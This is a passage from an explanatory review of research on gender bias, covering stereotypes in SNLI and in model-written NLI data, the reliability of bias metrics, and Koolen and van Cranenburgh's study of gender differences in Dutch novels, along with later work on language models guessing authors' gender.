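Workers' individual habits could matter as well as their instructions. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three other crowdsourced datasets, in which a few workers had written most of the examples. Telling a model who wrote each example improved its accuracy on all three. On one question-answering dataset, accuracy fell by up to 23 points when the test examples came from workers who had written none of the training examples. The effect was weak in MultiNLI, SNLI's successor, which is far larger than the other two datasets. Geva and colleagues didn't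 test SNLI or look for stereotypes, but their results suggest checking whether a few workers account for the associations in the 2017 lists. The likelihood ratio test treats all pairings as independent, so a few prolific workers who often used "gossip" could make the association look more general than it is.

### Do trained models make stereotyped inferences?

Dev, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring and Mitigating Biased Inferences of Word Embeddings*, tested three models trained on SNLI. They generated over two million sentence pairs, such as "The driver owns a cabinet" and "The man owns a cabinet". A driver may be of any gender, so the correct label is always neutral, but the models predicted it only 39% to 40% of the time. One model predicted that "The driver owns a cabinet" implies "The man owns a cabinet" and contradicts "The woman owns a cabinet".

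Dev and colleagues blamed the word embeddings inside the models rather than SNLI. When they removed the direction between "he" and "she" from one set of embeddings, the share of neutral answers rose from 39% to 52%. The embeddings therefore contributed to the problem, but because every model was trained on SNLI, the experiment doesn't measure SNLI's contribution.

In *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Sharma, Dey and Sinha (2021) trained the same three language models on either SNLI or MultiNLI. They tested the models on sentences about people in various occupations, paired with hypotheses such as "This text talks about a female occupation". On sentences from other datasets, swapping "female" for "male" changed the probability of entailment more after training on SNLI than after MultiNLI for all three models, by an average of 27 to 42 points compared with 21 to 31. However,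 one model gave the same answer for both genders more often after training on SNLI (71% of the time) than after MultiNLI (64%).

This fits the 2017 prediction but doesn't confirm it. SNLI consists of sentences about photographs, while MultiNLI includes fiction, letters and telephone conversations, so stereotypes are only one of many differences between them. Sharma and colleagues also removed "neutral" as a possible answer, so the models had to choose between "entailment" and "contradiction". *On Measuring Social Biases in Prompt-Based Multi-Task Learning* (2022) criticises the study's hypotheses as synthetic.

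Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) showed in *The Tail Wagging the Dog* that scores on Dev's test can change when the sentences are reworded in ways that should not affect gender bias. Making the verbs negative, as in "the doctor did not buy", cut one model's bias score from 41.64 to 13.40 and changed its rank against another model.

Part of the trouble is that Dev's measure treats every answer other than neutral as bias. If a model decides that "The nurse is playing tennis" contradicts "The woman is playing tennis", it has made a mistake, but not a stereotyped one. Anantaprayoon, Kaneko and Okazaki (2023), in *Evaluating Gender Bias of Pre-trained Language Models in Natural Language Inference*, proposed a score that averages three shares:

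- entailment answers when the gender fits the stereotype of the occupation
- contradiction answers when it goes against the stereotype
- all answers other than neutral when the occupation has no clear stereotype

They trained models with known amounts of planted bias. In English, the planted amount had a correlation of 0.999 with the new score and −0.263 with Dev's. The experiment kept the total number of wrong training examples constant, so a measure that counts all errors was unlikely to succeed. The new score doesn't fully avoid this problem, since its third part still counts plain mistakes as bias.

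### Language models in place of crowdworkers

Researchers now often have language models write training data because this is cheaper than paying people. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) tested whether this also avoids SNLI's problems. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B almost the same instructions the crowdworkers had received, along with a third of SNLI's training captions. Each model produced about 134,000 training pairs. They checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, 93% of the crowdworkers', 90% of Llama's and 84% of Mistral's. They left out a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77% of its labels.

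The models took even more shortcuts than people did when writing hypotheses. A classifier that saw only the hypothesis found the right label 86% to 96% of the time for model-written sentences, compared with 72% for human-written ones. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, mostly in captions meant to be false.

Proebsting and Poliak then repeated the PMI analysis. One version pairs a word in the caption with words in the new sentence, as the 2017 analysis did. The table gives the top five words for sentences that might be true.

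| Writer | Analysis | "Women" in caption | "Men" in caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | Rudinger and colleagues | actresses, gossip, husbands, womens, nuns | lumberjacks, mens, supervisors, thieves, homosexual |
| Crowdworkers | Proebsting and Poliak | woman, party, a, group, tall | businessmen, crew, workers, charity, construction |
| GPT-4 | Proebsting and Poliak | ladies, fruits, vegetables, female, restaurant | guys, foundation, industrial, soldiers, workers |
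| Llama 2 | Proebsting and Poliak | ladies, shopping, choreographed, store, local | cowboys, soldiers, complex, fishermen, workers |
| Mistral 7B | Proebsting and Poliak | females, female, woman, singing, show | workers, soldiers, cowboys, long-distance, vendors |

The two rows for crowdworkers have no words in common, although both describe SNLI. The later analysis used fewer captions and a minimum count of three instead of five. PMI would seldom rank a word as common as "a" this high in a large sample, so some of these lists may be based on few sentences. The general pattern is more stable than the individual words. Physical work and soldiering appear for men, and shopping, food and entertainment appear for women.

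The other version uses words that occur together within the new sentence, and it shows the stereotypes more clearly. GPT-4's words for "woman" included "oven", "cookies", "baking" and "heels", and those for "man" included "suit", "mowing" and "beard". Llama associated women with tea and socialising and men with football, while Mistral linked "woman" to "baby" and "sewing" and "men" to "boxing" and "fighting".

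There were exceptions. Llama and Mistral both associated "woman" with "scientist", but in sentences that were definitely true, so the word probably reflects what the captions described. The models and the crowdworkers worked from the same captions, which may also explain other similarities between them. When the models had to write something false about women, their typical words included "business", "meeting" and "football". The models used these words to describe what the women were *not* doing, but a simple count would still associate women with business.

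The models rarely mentioned race or ethnicity, and the results for those words were mostly uninformative. Proebsting and Poliak also noted that they used a single prompt, and that three models are a poor match for a large pool of workers. All three models date from 2023, so newer ones may write differently.

Replacing people with models doesn't necessarily make stereotypes stronger. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025) compared associations between gender words and stereotypical adjectives in people and in three language models. People and all three models showed gender stereotypes, but people's were the strongest. The distinction between human-written and model-written data is also becoming less clear. Proebsting and Poliak cite an estimate that 33% to 46% of the crowdworkers on one summarising task probably used a language model.

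Bias can grow when a model is trained on its own writing. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies, had it write new ones, trained it on those, and repeated the process five times. They scored how unequally the model recognised the occupations of men and women. The score was 10.3 at the start and 13.2 after training on the human biographies. When each new biography began with the opening words of a real one, the score rose to 15.8 after one round and 20.4 after four. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed in the first round, so that test alone would not have revealed the increase in bias. When the model instead wrote whole biographies after seeing three real examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round and fell to 13.5 by the fifth, but by then the model had also become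 worse at recognising occupations overall.

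## Can text analysis compare male and female authors without producing stereotypes?

Text analysis can compare male and female authors without producing stereotypes, but the usual methods make this difficult. Koolen and van Cranenburgh showed that even a collection with almost equal numbers of novels by men and women gives results that match gender stereotypes. They suspected that genre and translation caused some of the differences. Their experiments make this plausible but don't measure how much these factors contribute.

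### The argument against dividing texts by gender

Researchers usually start by dividing texts into male and female groups. Koolen and van Cranenburgh argue that this already invites stereotypes, because any difference between the groups looks like an effect of gender. The next step is essentialism, which attributes the difference to supposedly innate qualities of all men or all women. Koolen and van Cranenburgh cite Paul Baker's analysis of research on recorded conversations in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English. Men and women spoke differently, but more of the women's recordings came from home and more of the men's from work.

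Researchers who use machine learning still choose the two categories, although the method can seem more objective because a program finds the differences itself and can be tested on texts it has never processed. High accuracy shows that the two groups of texts differ but doesn't explain why. If men had written most of the thrillers in a collection and women most of the romances, a program could guess gender well just by telling thrillers from romances.

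Koolen and van Cranenburgh's two practical concerns, dataset bias and interpretation bias, follow from this. In one of their examples of interpretation bias, Matthew Jockers and David Mimno studied nineteenth-century novels and plotted only the topics that fitted gender stereotypes, although these were a small part of their results. The opposite mistake is to dismiss a result because it doesn't fit a stereotype. A revised version of the paper in Koolen's doctoral thesis, *Reading Beyond the Female* (2018), gives the example of a researcher who found that "song" was typical of male poets and treated this as inexplicable.

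The two researchers still wanted to study gender, because women's novels are less likely to receive reviews and prizes. Women made up only 26% of the nominees for the two best-known Dutch literary prizes from 2007 to 2012. Visser, van Cranenburgh and Nguyen later found in *A Distant Reading of Gender Bias in Dutch Literary Prizes* that the inequality increases during selection, which they could not have discovered without recording the writers' gender.

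### Differences in 401 popular novels

The first collection contains 401 Dutch-language novels, including translations, that were bestsellers or library favourites. Women wrote 49% of them and men 48%. The rest were by authors of unknown gender or by mixed-gender pairs. Koolen and van Cranenburgh analysed the novels with a Dutch version of Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts words by category. Of its 66 categories, 48 differed significantly between men and women after correcting for the number of tests. The table shows some of the largest differences as percentages of all words. A positive effect size (Cohen's d) means women used more of these words.

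| Category | Women | Men | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 12.58 | 10.14 | 1.22 |
| Emotion | 2.84 | 2.35 | 1.12 |
| Thought processes ("know", "cause") | 5.51 | 5.03 | 0.69 |
| Body | 1.30 | 1.06 | 0.63 |
| Occupation | 0.54 | 0.67 | −0.75 |
| Numbers | 0.61 | 0.79 | −0.86 |
| Articles ("a", "the") | 8.48 | 9.71 | −1.08 |

Most of these results fit stereotypes, with more emotion in women's novels and more about numbers and work in men's. The result for thought processes does not fit, since people tend to associate reasoning with men.

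Men's and women's novels overlap a lot even in pronoun use, where they differ most. If pronoun use follows a bell curve in both groups, about 12% of men's novels contain more pronouns than the average novel by a woman. The two curves share 2Φ(−d/2) of their area, which is 54% for a d of 1.22. Someone who guessed "woman" for every novel above 11.36%, the midpoint between the two averages, and "man" for every novel below it would be right Φ(d/2) of the time, or 73%.

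Romantic novels, almost all by women, made up a tenth of the collection, but they don't fully explain the stereotypical differences, which remained when the researchers looked only at general fiction and suspense. These genres also contain different kinds of books. In general fiction, more of the novels originally written in Dutch were by men, and more of the translations were by women. Suspense includes the Dutch "literary thriller", a subgenre with its own style, in which a female author is part of the formula. The audience may also matter, since a survey of about 14,000 readers found that men rarely read the female authors in this collection.

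### Fifty prize nominees

To reduce confounders, Koolen and van Cranenburgh compared fifty novels nominated for the two prizes. All were literary novels originally written in Dutch, and none belonged to the first collection. The researchers expected few differences between men and women, and no LIWC category differed significantly.

They warned that this could be due to the small sample, and a calculation supports the warning. With 24 novels by women and 26 by men, the standard error of d is about √(1/24 + 1/26) = 0.28. For a single test at their threshold of 0.01, a difference would have to reach a d of about 0.76 to be significant. If only one of the 66 categories really differed, its d would have to reach about 1.16 to pass the correction for multiple tests. In the larger collection, about 0.27 was enough. Most of the differences in the table would therefore have failed the test even if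 they had been as large among the nominees.

The effect sizes are more informative but mixed. For occupation and anger, the averages for men and women became almost equal, with a d below 0.1. Five effect sizes grew, with negations, positive emotions, thought processes, friends and money becoming more strongly associated with women. Most of the others shrank a little. Chance could explain many of these changes, since an effect size from fifty novels has a margin of error of about ±0.55.

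In *Summary Reading beyond the female*, an English summary of the thesis, Koolen writes that the gender differences were "much smaller" among the nominees and that this shows the importance of genre. "Much smaller" is accurate for occupation and anger but too strong for the LIWC results as a whole.

### A program that took literary novels for men's work

Koolen and van Cranenburgh also trained a program to predict the author's gender. One version used word frequencies and the other used character trigrams, which are sequences of three characters. They trained both versions on the popular novels and tested them on the nominees and on popular novels left out of the training. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of a group's novels that the program identifies with the share of its predictions for that group that are correct.

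| Result | Popular novels | Nominees |
|---|---|---|
| F1, words | 82.9 | 70.6 |
| F1, character trigrams | 80.4 | 66.4 |
| Women identified correctly, words | 170 of 196 | 12 of 24 |
| Men identified correctly, words | 151 of 191 | 24 of 26 |

The paper describes the drop as "almost 10" points, but it is 12.3 points with words and 14.0 with trigrams. Koolen changed the wording to "more than 10" in the thesis. The share of correct answers with words fell from 83% to 72%. A standard test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.06, so the evidence for a real drop is weak.

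With the nominees, the program's accuracy fell from 87% to 50% for women but rose from 79% to 92% for men. If the nominees simply had fewer signs of gender in their style, accuracy should have fallen for both. Koolen attributes the difference to the training data. Most of the bestselling literary novels originally written in Dutch were by men, so the program probably learned to treat features of Dutch literary fiction as signs of a male author. This is the study's best evidence that a program trained to recognise gender can respond to something other than gender.

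One of the two men the program labelled as women is a transgender man whose novel was published before his transition. The researchers categorized him as a man, so the program's answer counted as an error, but it would have counted as correct if they had categorized him as a woman.

The words that influenced the program don't easily explain its answers either. In a sample of moderately common ones, "champagne", "docile" and "lock" made it more likely to classify a writer as female, while "crumble", "slice" and the verb "iron" made it more likely to classify a writer as male. The program used thousands of such features, so a short list explains little about how it reached an answer.

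But the program was still right for 72% of the nominees, compared with the 52% it would have gotten right by always answering "man". Some of the differences it learned from popular fiction therefore also exist in prize-nominated novels. The study can't show whether they come from gender itself or from something else that differs between these men and women.

### How much does confounding explain?

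The two collections differ in genre, translation, prestige, popularity and size. When a gap between men and women is smaller among the nominees, the comparison can't show which of these differences is responsible. A statistical model of the 401 popular novels with gender, genre and translation as separate factors would have addressed the question more directly. Comparing only translated novels would also have helped.

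Whether genre should count as a confounder is also debatable. If publishers steer women towards romance, then genre is one way an author's gender affects the text, and controlling for it removes part of the effect. *Computing the Formal and Institutional Boundaries of Contemporary Genre and Literary Fiction* (2025) concludes that author gender affects where the boundary between genre and literary fiction lies. Controlling for genre makes sense when studying whether men and women write the same kind of book differently, but it would hide whether the book market leads them to write different kinds.

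### Dialogue and physical appearance

Koolen and van Cranenburgh also used a topic model, which finds groups of words that tend to occur close together. Among the nominees, the topics with the largest gender differences included military matters, which were more common in men's novels, and "settling down" (marriage, home and children), which was more common in women's. This fits stereotypes, but Koolen found that "settling down" was more prominent than military matters in 47 of the 50 novels, including most of those by men. A few novels with a lot of military content accounted for much of the gender difference.

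Another of these topics was dialogue and informal language. Six of the women's novels that the program had labelled correctly scored higher on it than the rest. The novel with the highest scores for "settling down" and "self-development", another topic typical of women, contained almost no dialogue, and the program attributed it to a man. Koolen suggests that some women write more dialogue and that this may explain why women's novels contain more pronouns and verbs on average.

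This is a good hypothesis because dialogue is full of "I" and "you". A researcher could test the hypothesis by counting pronouns separately in dialogue and narration. So far, the evidence comes from a few novels that Koolen examined after the results were known. More than half of the women's novels did not score high on dialogue. She also warns against extending the results to all literary novels.

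The thesis also follows up on the body category, in which male nominees varied more than female nominees. Koolen marked descriptions of physical appearance in the opening chapters of thirty novels, half of them literary and half chick lit (humorous novels about young women, work and love). She expected more descriptions in chick lit but found more in the literary novels. According to *Summary Reading beyond the female*, male literary authors wrote the most descriptions, usually of women and from the viewpoint of a male main character.

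The person described may therefore matter more than the author. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another collection of novels. Male and female novelists described female characters similarly and differed only in how many traits associated with women they gave to male characters.

### Larson's advice on labels

Koolen and van Cranenburgh focused mainly on what differs between men's and women's texts besides the author's gender. Larson (2017), who spoke before them in Valencia, asked how researchers decide who is a man or a woman. In *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, he found that hardly any of the studies he examined defined gender, and many did not explain how they had labelled people. One team found Twitter users through fraternities, sororities and hygiene products for men or women, then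 tried to predict the users' gender from their tweets. This is partly circular, because the team had used stereotypical interests to choose the people in each group.

Larson gives researchers four pieces of advice:

- State what theory of gender the study uses.
- Use gender only when the research question requires it.
- Explain how each person or text received a label.
- When asking people for their gender, respect the difficulty some have in answering.

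Larson prefers to let people identify their own gender. In a 2016 study, he gave participants an empty text box and received eight labels, which he combined into "Gender F" and "Gender M". He admitted that this was still binary, but readers could see how he had made the division and criticise it. A reviewer worried that the second piece of advice would discourage people from checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that gender is necessary for such checks, so a study like Tatman's would be legitimate.

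Koolen and van Cranenburgh only partly follow this advice. They say they use two categories for practical reasons, and they explain the label for the transgender author, but not how they labelled the other novelists. The advice also doesn't prevent dataset bias, since carefully labelled texts can still differ in genre.

*Analyzing Gender Bias within Narrative Tropes* (2020) is closer to what Larson recommends. The researchers labelled the gender of 2,521 authors by hand and used a program to predict it from common plot devices in their books. The program was right 71% of the time, compared with 64% for always choosing the more common gender. They used it only to find which plot devices were associated with men or women, not to guess the gender of unlabelled authors. *Crossing the Gender Binary* (2026) criticises later research on language models for still treating gender categories as stable.

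Researchers can cite these warnings and still make the mistakes. Honig's bachelor's thesis, *On frogs and swings* (2024), summarises Koolen and van Cranenburgh's argument at length. Honig then trained a language model to guess the gender of Dutch children from 240 stories they had told. It was right 63% of the time on average over ten rounds of testing. Honig examined the most successful round, which reached 79%, and found that adventure and technology pointed to boys and personal relationships to girls. He took agreement with earlier research as a sign that the method worked, but this is weak support because the earlier studies may share the same confounders.

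### Guessing gender with language models

Language models can now predict a writer's gender without special training, but they rely on stereotypes. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) gave a model the ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, after removing messages in which people stated their gender or other personal characteristics. The model reached an F1 score of 0.76 for gender, but it labelled half the women as men, the same share as in the experiment with Dutch prize nominees. Its explanations often cited technical subjects as evidence that the writer was a man.

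*Stop Tracking Me!* (2026) includes an example of similar reasoning, in which a model's explanation cited the writer's role as treasurer of a canoe club and described it as "typically filled by males". Such explanations may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the errors about women are a problem either way.

Models do much worse with less text. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) asked the model Kimi K2.6 to guess people's gender from a single conversation. It scored 58.6, compared with 49.8 for always naming the largest group, and it guessed "male" too often.

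They also tested whether earlier conversations affected the advice that three other models gave. Recommended salaries differed by around $100 between gender groups, but by up to $20,000 between individual conversations. Conversation topic predicted the advice better than the person's gender did. Since men and women partly discuss different topics, an effect of topic could look like an effect of gender in a comparison by gender alone.

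Editing can also change the apparent gender of a text's author. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports that classifiers labelled authors as male more often after language models had rewritten their texts (d = 0.37). The authors were the same, so the classifiers were responding to style. As more people edit their writing with language models, it will become harder to attribute differences in style to the authors themselves.
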